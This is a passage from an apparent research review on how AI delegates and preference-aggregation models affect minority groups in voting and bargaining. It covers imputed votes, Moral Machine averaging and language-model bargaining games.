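Shah and colleagues got their encouraging results for absent voters under even more favourable conditions. They simulated 14 majority voters and 6 minority voters over 50 rounds, each with five options. The software delegates learned from each voter's own past votes, using the same kind of formula that had generated those votes, so they didn't apply a shared demographic stereotype to members of a group. Voters in both groups were equally likely to be absent, whereas real abstention rates often differ between groups.

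In these simulations, fairness remained fairly stable until voters missed more than half the rounds, which left the delegates too few votes to learn from. Shah and colleagues also measured how often the delegates preserved the outcome, but they counted a match with either the full-turnout result or the result with absent voters left out, so delegates who never changed the result would get a perfect score. A substitution test would count only matches with the full-turnout result and would report the gains of the six minority voters separately.

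### Minorities when a system averages preferences

Some systems average people's preferences into a single model before making any decision. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) shows that a minority can lose influence this way even when the preferences are accurate. The paper examines a proposal based on the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. The proposal represents each person's preferences as a list of weights on features of the options, then averages the lists.

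In the simplified case, everyone within a group has the same weights. If we picture each group's weights as an arrow, with an angle $\theta$ between the two arrows, the groups disagree about a share $\theta/180°$ of all cases. If the averaged arrow lies at an angle $\phi$ from the majority's, the minority wins $\phi/\theta$ of those cases. The results for a minority that makes up 30% of the population are as follows:

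| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |

The minority always wins less than 30%, and it does worst when the groups disagree most.

Imputation errors also change how often the minority wins, in ways that are hard to guess. Suppose the true angle is 60°, but the model makes the minority's preferences too similar to the majority's and halves the angle to 30°. The minority then wins only 15% of the real disputes. If the model instead doubles the angle to 120°, the minority wins 42%, because its exaggerated weights pull the average further towards its side. At 170°, it wins 12%, because its arrow points almost directly against the majority's and mostly shortens the average instead of turning it. A moderately exaggerated gap would help this minority, while a flattened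 or extremely exaggerated one would harm it.

One remedy is to keep the groups' preferences separate until the vote. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) trained a model for each country in the Moral Machine data and had the models vote under several rules. A single model trained on all the countries gave results similar to ordinary approval voting, which suggests that it favoured majority opinions. Proportional rules can give smaller blocs a share of the decisions, but only blocs that have their own model, so people who disagree with most of their country would still not be represented separately.

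### Losses in a bargain

None of these studies measures what groups lose when the Nash bargaining solution uses imputed utilities. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) comes closest, because it records each group's gains and losses in a bargain. But its games use known payoffs instead of imputed ones, and majority and unanimous voting instead of the Nash bargaining solution.

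In Ali's games, a language model plays three representatives, each told to get the best payoff for its own group. One of them puts a single plan to a vote, and every group gets its fallback if the plan fails. Twelve games with conflicting interests were each played twice under majority voting and twice under unanimous voting. Under majority voting, 15 of the 24 plans passed, and all 15 left one group worse off than its fallback. Under unanimous voting, two plans passed, and both benefited everyone.

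A further 60 games under unanimity show how a group can lose before the vote. In each game, the representative whose group was at risk asked for a plan that would benefit all three groups. Without extra help, the proposer put such a plan to the vote and passed it in only 6 games. When Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, this happened in 31 games. The representatives always voted against plans that would harm their own group, but they could get only the fallback by vetoing.

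In one game, a group with a fallback of 42 points asked for a plan that would give it 58. The proposer instead offered one worth 33 to the group, and the group's representative blocked it. A substitution test that compared only the offered plan with the fallback would show that the group protected itself, but not that it could have gained 16 points. Evaluators should also ask each group which plans it would have proposed, and rerun the rule with those plans included.
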